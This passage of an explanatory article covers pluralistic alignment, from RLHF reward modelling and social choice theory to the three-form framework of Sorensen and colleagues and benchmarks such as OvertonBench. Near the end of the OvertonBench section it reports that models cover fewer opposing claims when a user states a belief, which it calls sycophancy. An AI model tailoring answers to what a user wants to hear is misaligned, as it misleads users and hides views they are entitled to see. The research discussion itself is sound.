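# Pluralistic alignment: the three-form framework, its workshops and its relation to social choice theory

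## Background: human feedback, reward models and voting rules

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that reflect people's differing values instead of a single averaged preference. Most of the work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and people do not always agree. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues responded to this training method by proposing three things a model could do when people disagree: present the range of reasonable answers, answer from a perspective the user requests, or give each answer as often as some population gives it. At the same conference, a group drawn largely from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, proposed a rival response to the method.

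### Training on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that developers have already trained on web text and then on examples of questions with good answers. People compare the model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people choose. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

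The standard method for training language models on human feedback comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36.

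The second model is the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which predicts how much people would prefer that response. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied to people's choices between short clips of an AI agent's behaviour. Write r(a) and r(b) for the rewards of two responses. Then

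P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The chance that a person picks a over b depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If a's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the last step the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. What changes is the policy, the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reward model is only an approximation, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint often ends up producing nonsense, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human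 Feedback*, note. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. If training reaches the exact optimum, each response ends up with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). A low β therefore turns small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour.

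RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one component beside instruction tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. He also covers direct preference optimization, which uses the comparisons to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. A program cannot check the answer to a question of value, so training on such questions still relies on preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) still describes RLHF as the standard approach to alignment, and one that does not directly address the problem of combining conflicting preferences.

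### Two annotators who disagree

Suppose Ana and Ben each supply half of the labels comparing two answers to the question of whether parents should read a teenager's messages. Answer A recommends it for safety, and answer B advises against it to preserve trust. Ana always picks A, and Ben always picks B. The reward model receives the prompt and the answers but not the annotator's name, so in its training data A wins half of the comparisons, and the best fit gives A and B equal rewards. Two annotators who had no opinion and tossed coins would have produced about the same data and rewards.

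If Ana supplies 70% of the labels and Ben 30%, the best fit scores A above B by the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, about 0.85. Ben chose B every time, but a single reward per answer can't record that, so the Bradley–Terry model represents his labels as noise, with people happening to choose the lower-scoring answer 30% of the time. Policy training can then enlarge the gap. If A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives them equally often, the optimal policy gives A 70% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1.

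The underlying assumption is that annotators are interchangeable and that conflicting labels are noisy observations of a common truth (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). This is reasonable for some tasks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers who compared summaries agreed with each other about 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that increase may be deference, but it suggests that much of the original disagreement came from oversights, which it is right to average out.

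Judgments of summaries depend little on values, however, and the same agreement rate can hide a different mix of disagreements. The InstructGPT labelers also agreed about 73% of the time, but their prompts occasionally touched on controversial subjects. Because of cost, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, so OpenAI could not tell from them which questions divided its contractors. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no training process could align a system to everyone's preferences at once, and that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, its members' labels might deserve extra weight.

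Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF on their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly and students who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal, but the comparisons record only what each person prefers, not how much it matters to them.

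### Voting rules and axioms

Social choice theorists have long studied the same difficulty in elections. They start with a profile, which is the full list of everyone's rankings of the options. A voting rule turns a profile into a collective result. An axiom is a property that theorists require the rule to have, not a self-evident truth. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded the modern theory, called his own axioms "value judgments".

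The obvious rule is to let the majority decide each pair of options. An option that beats every other option in these head-to-head votes is a Condorcet winner, but there may not be one. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, and whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another.

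The Borda count avoids cycles by adding up points. An option earns one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it, and the highest total wins. Other rules resolve the same conflicts differently. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
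|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules pick three different winners from these same ballots. The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, so it eliminates C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ballots contain a majority cycle, which ranked pairs breaks by discarding the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

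### Arrow's theorem

Earlier writers had compared particular rules. Arrow listed the properties one might want and asked which rules have them all. In the modern statement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are finitely many people, more than two options, and five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
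- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity, also called weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, whatever they think of other options.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

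Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five. Put the other way round, any rule that satisfies the first four is a dictatorship.

Pairwise majority voting fails the social ordering condition because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails independence. Suppose one voter ranks four options ABCD and two others rank them BACD. B scores 8 points and A scores 7. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom, giving ACDB, B drops to 6 and A wins with 7, even though no voter has changed their preference between A and B. B is still the Condorcet winner. The example also shows that voters can gain by voting tactically, since a voter who favours A can help it by insincerely ranking B last.

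Independence is nevertheless the condition that theorists usually give up. Relaxing the demand for a full ranking helps little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if collective indifference is allowed to be inconsistent, the remaining rules give a veto to each member of some group. Conitzer and colleagues state that when rankings are the only input, avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes requires weakening independence, so that views about C may affect the order of A and B. There is a fair argument that they should. Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the US presidential election of 2000 and voters' opinions of him were observable, so it is odd to call those opinions irrelevant to the choice between Bush and Gore. The main argument against weakening independence is the tactical voting just described.

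Two further ways around Arrow's theorem change the rule's inputs. If the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point, pairwise majority voting among an odd number of people always yields a ranking, with the median person's favourite on top. People can also supply more information than rankings. Ranking options by their median grade, on a scale such as good, acceptable and poor, satisfies versions of all five conditions adapted to grades, and utilities that are comparable across people also make many rules possible. The comparisons in ordinary RLHF contain neither grades nor comparable utilities, so they are close to the ordinal information that Arrow assumed.

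### The case against averaging, 2023 to early 2024

In July 2023 Casper and colleagues published a survey that divided RLHF's weaknesses into tractable problems and fundamental ones, which require a method other than RLHF. They listed among the fundamental problems that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They observed that earlier projects had reported agreement rates between 63% and 77%, and that when developers model the disagreement as noise, the majority's preferences prevail.

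In October 2023, Mishra applied Arrow's impossibility theorem to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. He treats each annotator as a voter who ranks a model's possible outputs, and concludes that no unique voting rule would let RLHF align a model while respecting democratic norms.

Arrow's theorem establishes that every voting rule breaks at least one of five conditions, so no rule can be defended as the only one that meets them all. The Borda count breaks only independence. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved two months later that reward learning, under idealised conditions, ranks responses just as the Borda count does. RLHF under those conditions therefore also breaks independence, whether or not its designers meant it to. The theorem does not determine how many rules are acceptable or whether annotators' actual rankings contain cycles, and it does not exclude a rule that most people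 would find fair. It also does not directly address systems that present several answers or vary them from user to user, because it applies to rules that return a single ranking.

Mishra's stronger claim, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, relies on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen showed that no voting rule can work for every combination of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and give each of at least two people the final say over a pair of options that concerns only that person. Mishra's illustration has two annotators and three outputs: that a political party is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. This example contains no conflict, because the collective ranking 2, 3, 1 gives both annotators their say and overrides no unanimous preference.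 There would be a conflict if B's ranking were 1, 2, 3. A's say would put 3 above 1 and B's would put 2 above 3, so the collective ranking would have to put 2 above 1, even though both annotators prefer 1 to 2.

Even the repaired example doesn't fully fit Sen's theorem, because a shared model's verdict on a political party is hardly a private matter for either annotator. The theorem applies better to how a model speaks to one person in that person's own conversation, where a developer need not impose one collective answer. Mishra similarly advises developers to build models for particular groups of users, with their preferences stated explicitly. He also asks developers to publish the voting rule they use, which the example of the 23 voters above justifies even without an impossibility theorem.

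Other researchers tried to preserve the disagreement in the data. In December 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed having the reward model estimate a spread of scores for each response, where a wide spread would indicate an answer that may divide people. The same month, social choice theorists and AI researchers met at a workshop in Berkeley. Their discussions led to the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, who describe pooling diverse feedback into one reward model as an opaque or flawed way of aggregating preferences. They presented it at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna, where Sorensen and colleagues also presented theirs.

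## The 2024 paper that named three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the names Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Its twelve authors worked at the University of Washington, Stanford, MIT and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They posted it as a preprint in February 2024 and presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, a category for papers that argue for a view rather than mainly report results.

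"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" addresses two questions that earlier calls for pluralism had left open: how, concretely, a system can be pluralistic, and how to design benchmarks that measure this. It defines three kinds of pluralistic model and three kinds of benchmark. It also reports a small experiment, which gave early evidence that RLHF and similar training move a model's answers away from the spread of answers people give. The ICML version keeps the definitions from the February version, adds a way of finding reasonable answers by survey, and tests one more family of models.

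### What the paper drew on

Sorensen had already helped to build a model of conflicting values. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) started from 31,000 situations that people had typed into the online demo of Delphi, a model that makes moral judgments. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation and to label whether each one counts for or against the action, which produced 218,000 entries. If someone tells a lie to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favor of it. The researchers then trained Kaleido, a smaller open model, to generate such considerations, rate their relevance and explain them.

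All three annotators approved 91% of the GPT-4 entries they checked. Evaluators preferred the largest Kaleido model's lists to GPT-4's 58% of the time. Longer lists may explain part of this preference, since a version of Kaleido tuned to list fewer items won only 39% of its comparisons. But length can't explain all of it, because the smallest model's lists were as long as the largest model's and won 32%.

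The evidence about whose values the lists contain is weaker. The team recruited 613 annotators from varied backgrounds and found no significant differences between groups, but all of them lived in the United States, and the study could have missed real differences. Crowdworkers asked to add missing considerations did so only 0.35% of the time, though people who see a ready-made list may not look hard for gaps. Kaleido's relevance scores correlated only weakly, at 0.25 to 0.31, with the share of people who thought a consideration relevant. A model can therefore list plausible considerations without accurately estimating how many people share them. The 2024 paper separates these abilities as Overton and distributional pluralism.

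Mitchell Gordon, another co-author of the 2024 paper, had worked on whose judgments a model should learn from. Developers usually train toxicity classifiers on the majority's label for each comment and discard the other labels. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model to predict each annotator's label. Whoever deploys the classifier then chooses a "jury", a mix of annotators whose predicted labels decide the outcome. When 18 online community moderators chose juries, non-White jurors had 2.9 times the representation they had in a large toxicity dataset, and the classifier's decision changed on 14% of comments. The 2024 paper uses juries as the basis of one kind of benchmark.

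Researchers used opinion surveys to compare models with populations. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 questions from US polls to nine models. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group made its answers only modestly more like that group's. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison across countries using a model from Anthropic. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

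Sorensen and colleagues say their work goes further in uniting these scattered approaches under concrete definitions. They also say that some of the kinds of pluralism they propose, such as Overton pluralism, had not been explored before, to their knowledge. The definition of Overton pluralism is newer than the idea, since Kaleido already generated sets of competing considerations.

Finally, Sorensen and colleagues claim to be new in arguing that developers should sometimes try to increase a model's pluralism, not just measure it. Santurkar and colleagues had called their dataset a probe and warned against optimising for it indiscriminately, because an exact match with US opinion may be undesirable and steerable models could create echo chambers. The disagreement is fairly narrow, since Sorensen and colleagues want more pluralism only where it suits the model's use.

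### Five arguments for pluralism

Three of the paper's five arguments are practical. First, users will want to customise AI systems within the limits developers set, and studying pluralism can reveal which values they might want a system to reflect. Second, disagreement is useful data, although RLHF treats it as noise, and a model that keeps track of differing views may make it easier to trace a decision to its source. Third, a single general-purpose model now serves many tasks and kinds of user, so a score for one averaged objective can hide where the model works badly.

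The other two arguments are mainly moral. Many modern societies value the acceptance of competing values in itself, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* contrasts this with RLHF, which a critic had described as preference-based utilitarianism. The paper also argues that AI systems should reflect human diversity because diversity is a desirable quality of human societies. It supports this by claiming that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation and that unfairness increases when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. If every bank used the same lending model, for instance, a person it wrongly rejected could not borrow from any of them. This is a good reason to want several different models, but a weaker reason to want one pluralistic model that everybody uses.

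The philosophers cited in the paper's moral case defend different kinds of pluralism. Value pluralism holds that there are several moral values, which do not reduce to a single "supervalue". Political pluralism concerns the limits a government may place on people's freedom to act on their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains that a defence of toleration does not need value pluralism, and that value pluralism does not imply that all value systems are equally true. The distinction affects what a developer would build. Kaleido's lists describe conflicts between values that one person can hold, such as honesty and concern for a friend's feelings, whereas the three forms of 2024 mostly concern disagreement between people.

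In a guest lecture at Stanford, *Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Sorensen quoted the political philosopher John Rawls, who wrote that a modern democracy contains incompatible yet reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. Sorensen added to this description the normative claim that alignment should support pluralistic values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, theorists in Rawls's tradition hold that deep disagreement arises from the normal functioning of human reasoning and not just from prejudice or self-interest. If they are right, better data will not end the disagreement, and developers have to decide how a model should handle it. But Rawls was asking how people who disagree can live together under just institutions, and his answer does not determine whether a chatbot should list their views, adopt one on request or reproduce them in proportion.

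### Correct and reasonable answers

The definitions share a notation in which a model M receives a query x and produces a response y. Steerable pluralism adds an attribute a, such as a political outlook, so the output becomes M(x, a). Distributional pluralism adds a population G, whose answers the model should match. The paper mainly discusses language models, but x and y could also be images or actions.

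They then distinguish between two kinds of answer:

- An answer is correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it.
- An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety.

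The question of whether fewer cars used a street this year than last has a correct answer, which a traffic count can provide, but the question of whether the city should close the street to cars has only reasonable answers.

Each definition combines a test of evidence with a test of agreement, and an answer needs to pass only one. When the tests conflict, a belief that the evidence has refuted can still count as a reasonable answer. If a quarter of the population holds the belief, it passes the agreement test, and nothing in the definition excludes answers that contradict a correct one. Requiring answers to pass both tests would exclude the refuted belief, but also well-supported views that few people hold.

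The 2024 paper addresses part of this danger. It warns that a badly defined set of reasonable answers could lead to false balance, as when a news report gives a fringe view the same weight as a well-supported one, and it suggests stating how much support or certainty each answer has. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues had tested for the same fault by writing ten plainly bad and ten plainly good situations. Their model, Kaleido, generated no considerations in favour of the bad actions or against the good ones, which they called limited evidence that it can avoid false balance. However, such extreme cases are easy to judge. The 2024 paper sets no figure for "overwhelming" or "significant", so whoever applies the definitions must decide whether, say, a view with 5% support is reasonable.

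### An example: car-free streets

In a survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the three forms with a hypothetical question: "Should the city expand car-free streets?" Suppose that a city's residents have these first choices, which are also hypothetical:

- A: expand them broadly (45%)
- B: expand them with exemptions, for example for disabled drivers and deliveries (35%)
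- C: make no change (20%)

Suppose also that all three answers are reasonable. The forms then lead to different behaviour:

| Form | What the model receives | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The question | A single response that presents A, B and C |
| Steerable | The question and an instruction to prioritise access for people with limited mobility | A response that argues from that priority, probably for B |
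| Distributional | The question | A in 45% of responses, B in 35% and C in 20% |

The Overton response would contain the same three answers if the shares were 60%, 25% and 15%. The steerable response doesn't depend on the shares, and would be just as faithful if only one resident in a hundred put mobility first. A distributional model might give one resident the case for A and the next the case for C, and neither would learn from a single response that other residents disagree. Such a model is therefore better suited to simulating a survey than to giving advice. Ordinary RLHF with a low β would give nearly everyone the same answer.

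The shares record only first choices. A has the most supporters, but if the residents who want no change prefer exemptions to broad expansion, B beats A by 55% to 45% in a head-to-head vote.

### What the authors leave open

Sorensen and colleagues think distributional pluralism may help people who use language models to study culture, but may be unsuitable for customer support, where a company needs predictable behaviour. Pluralism of any kind may be less necessary where a task has a single correct objective, such as winning a two-player game.

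They also warn that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions, and that Overton pluralism may conflict with distributional pluralism. In the street example, an Overton model always answers the bare question by presenting all three views, while a distributional model has to answer with A alone 45% of the time, so no model can do both. Steerable pluralism is easier to combine with either because it applies when the user supplies a perspective. A system can also improve on all three measures by working in different modes. In his lecture, Sorensen reported such gains for Modular Pluralism, a method that combines specialist models, each trained on data from a particular community.

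"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" argues for clearer and more pluralistic approaches but deliberately leaves open to whom, or to what, AI should be aligned. Applying its definitions still requires answering part of that question, since someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a user may request and which population sets the proportions. In the street example, support for A might fall below 45% if the survey included commuters from the suburbs. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat the choice of whose preferences count as separate from the choice of form.

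In her talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that developers in this field usually base such choices on implicit assumptions about what is legitimate, with little justification for preferring one approach to another. She warns that without a grounding in theories of pluralism and democracy, the result could be "pluralistic washings". Sorensen and colleagues cite some of those theories, but their definitions do not depend on any of them. They accept that the definitions are hard to put into practice, and ask anyone who does so to justify their choices carefully.

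## Overton pluralism: presenting the range of reasonable answers

In political science, the Overton window is the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues extend the term to questions of any kind. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all answers that count as reasonable, on either evidence or public agreement. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if

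M(x) = W(x)

The equals sign means that the model must present every answer in the window and no answer outside it. A list can do this, as can prose that combines the answers. A response that argues for only one reasonable answer does not meet the definition, even if it argues well.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism mainly for advice. Language models often give advice confidently but inconsistently, and their advice influences what users later think. An Overton-pluralistic model presents several reasonable answers, so users have to weigh them.

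### Building a window and scoring a response

Nobody can look up W(x), so developers have to estimate it. Sorensen and colleagues outline a procedure. For the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets, it would run as follows:

1. Survey the residents and collect their answers.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. "Close the whole centre to cars" and "no more driving downtown" would both count as A, broad expansion. The other groups are B, expansion with exemptions, and C, no change.
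3. Filter out unreasonable answers. The developer can set a minimum level of support, poll people on which answers are reasonable, or impose a rule, for example for safety.
4. Extract the answers from the model's response and compare them with the window.

With 45% of residents for A, 35% for B and 20% for C, a minimum of 10% support leaves all three in the window. Suppose that a model presents A and B, omits C, and adds D, a ban on cars everywhere in the city, which no resident in the survey supports. Two standard measures describe the result:

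recall = answers in both the response and the window / answers in the window = 2/3

precision = answers in both the response and the window / answers in the response = 2/3

Wu and Bodhwani call these coverage and validity, and argue that neither is enough alone. If the model added C and ten more proposals that nobody supports, its recall would rise to 1 but its precision would fall to 3/14. A response that presented only A would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/3. The scorer also has to merge paraphrases, because otherwise the model could raise its precision to 3/4 by stating A twice.

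The scores also depend on the filter. With a minimum of 25% support, C is excluded from the window, so the original response, which never mentioned C, has a recall of 1.

### What tuning did to the range of views

Earlier studies had found that training on human feedback makes a model's responses less varied. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, examined what variety was lost. They compared a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had tuned for conversation. They asked both models 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, and sampled five responses to each.

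On the controversial questions, the overlap in vocabulary between responses to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the tuned one, where 1 means identical sets of words. The tuned model's responses were also about eleven times as long. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base response was and how much of its content the tuned model's response covered. The base responses that were covered least tended to be unhelpful.

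GPT-4 also sorted the responses to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the tuned model mostly presented both sides and did so consistently across samples. Views that had been spread over several responses now appeared together in one, which Lake and colleagues describe as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. With suitable examples and hints in the prompt, the base model could produce very similar responses without further training, so tuning seems to have brought out an ability the model already had.

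The study is good evidence that responses can vary less without covering fewer views, but weaker evidence that tuned models cover the whole range. GPT-4 is also a tuned model and may give too little weight to the same content that Llama 2 Chat leaves out. The comparison also can't detect views that the base model never produces, as Lake and colleagues acknowledge. "Both" is also a poor answer to some questions, such as the study's question about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark.

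### OvertonBench: asking people whether a response represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), including Sorensen, measured coverage against the views of actual people. They consider simple yes-or-no questions like those of Lake and colleagues unsuitable for a benchmark. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions: 15 on US political disputes such as tariffs and gun control, and 45 on subjects such as religion, family and work.

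They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, in proportions that matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant took three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, a participant did three things:

- wrote a short answer giving their own view;
- rated responses from eight models, from 1 to 5, on how far each one represented their perspective;
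- voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten answers by other participants.

A clustering algorithm adapted from Polis, an online platform for public deliberation, identifies viewpoints by grouping participants who voted alike. The participants' votes therefore decide which answers belong together, rather than a language model's judgment of which are similar in meaning. The groups are distinct but overlap. On average, participants approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it.

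A response covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the response an average rating of at least 4. The score for a question is the share of viewpoints covered, and a model's OvertonScore is its average over all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it. On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. The response from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, a call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%), so it scored 0.33, or 0.66 with weights. The other seven models covered none of the six.

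These are the scores after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions:

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
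| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

In the first column, only Gemma's score differs significantly from the average. The ranking also depends on the subject. o4-mini did best on the political questions and was significantly below average on the others, while DeepSeek V3 did the reverse. Even taken together, all eight responses to every question covered only 69% of the viewpoints. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking can't be used to judge current ones.

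The scores are low partly because the algorithm divides opinion finely. On gay conversion therapy it found 13 viewpoints, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two, for a score of 0.15. Those two groups contained 82% of the roughly sixty participants, so the other eleven contained about one person each on average. One person in sixty is hard to call a significant share of the population, and Sorensen and colleagues had proposed a threshold to exclude answers with so little support.

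Weighting solves that problem, but only one of the eight models, DeepSeek V3, scored above 0.52, the weighted score a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy because people who share a view still disagree about whether a response represents it.

**Neutrality.** A response can be neutral without representing a range of views. For example, a vague answer about car-free streets can avoid favouring any side without stating anybody's view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results with Model Slant, a study in which people judged the political slant of models' responses. For the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies share, the models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41). *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites this as proof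 that pluralism is more than safe, centrist output, but seven models are too few to prove it. If neutrality and coverage were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time.

Because human studies are slow and expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's ratings on the political questions from the participant's written answer and ratings of other responses. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but each test replaced the ratings of only one model and kept the human ratings of the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first in the predictions and seventh in the human ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the automated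 version as a first filter, followed by a human study of the finalists, and these figures suggest that the human study is necessary.

OvertonBench gives models a question but no information about the person asking it. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* instead breaks real discussions into separate claims and checks how many a response covers. It found that responses cover fewer claims when the user reveals their own belief. This is an instance of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and it means that users who mention their opinion may see fewer opposing ones.

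### Training a small model to cover more views

The simplest way to get several views from a model is to ask for them. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) instead trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to present several views without being asked.

They started from the situations in the *Value Kaleidoscope* dataset, for which GPT-4 had listed relevant values, rights and duties. Fu and colleagues removed entries that repeated an idea and had another model extend short lists, so that each situation had at least five reference perspectives. They first trained their models on example responses, each a list of perspectives followed by a summary in prose. Then came reinforcement learning, in which a program scored each response. The score has three parts:

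- Coverage, worth up to 1.5, depends on the share of reference perspectives that the response matches.
- Uniqueness, worth up to 0.3, depends on the share of the response's perspectives that are distinct from one another.
- Format is worth up to 0.2.

A small language model matches perspectives to references by sentence similarity. The matching is one to one, so a single vague sentence can't match several references. Suppose there are five references and a response lists six perspectives. Three of the six match a reference, and two of the six have the same meaning. The response's coverage is 3/5, which scores 1.2, and its uniqueness is 5/6, which scores 0.2.

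Fu and colleagues found that without the uniqueness reward, the model kept lengthening its responses to get more matches. With it, the length levelled off. But no part of the reward measures precision. A perspective that matches no reference isn't penalized as long as it differs from the others, so in the street example the model could add D without lowering its reward.

Fu and colleagues tested the models on other situations from the same dataset and scored each response from 0 to 100 on how strongly it implied the reference perspectives. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 27.3 when instructed to consider many perspectives and 47.2 after training, without the instruction. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the instruction, as did the combined specialist models of Modular Pluralism.

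This comparison favours the trained models in two ways. First, the references come from the same machine-written lists used to train them, so part of the gain may come from learning what those lists look like. Second, the references are values, rights and duties, but the instruction to the untrained models suggested viewpoints such as historical, technical and economic ones. Naming values, rights and duties in the instruction might have narrowed the gap.

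The OvertonBench questions are a fairer test because their viewpoints come from people and the models did not train on these questions. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.43, the untrained version with the instruction scored 0.34, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. So the training helps on unfamiliar questions, but Qwen3-8B no longer beats GPT-5.4.

### Why the altered judge prompt matters

That 0.43 measures something different from the scores in the table above, so it does not show that a small trained model has overtaken DeepSeek V3. Fu and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in place of human raters, and they changed its instructions. In the original version, the judge predicts how well the response as a whole represents a participant's view. In the altered version, it rates whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the view.

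A resident who wants no change to the streets might give 3 out of 5 to a response that presents A, B and C equally well, since two-thirds of it argues for things she opposes. Under the altered prompt, she could justify a 4 or 5 because her view is there and easy to find. If everyone in her group reacted as she did, the response would fail to cover C under the original rule but would cover it under the new one.

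Fu and colleagues argue that the original prompt often favours responses that take one side. This is a reasonable objection to a measure of pluralism, and it may apply to the human ratings too, since participants answered much the same question. The altered prompt is closer to the formal definition, under which a response only has to contain each reasonable answer, but the original is closer to what a person experiences. A reader may have good reason to feel unrepresented by a response that mentions her view once and opposes it throughout the rest. Fu and colleagues describe their version as an adjusted setting, not a replacement. Their scores can be compared with one another but not with those of Poole-Dayan and colleagues, whose checks against human ratings also used a different judge and prompt.

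### Who decides what is reasonable

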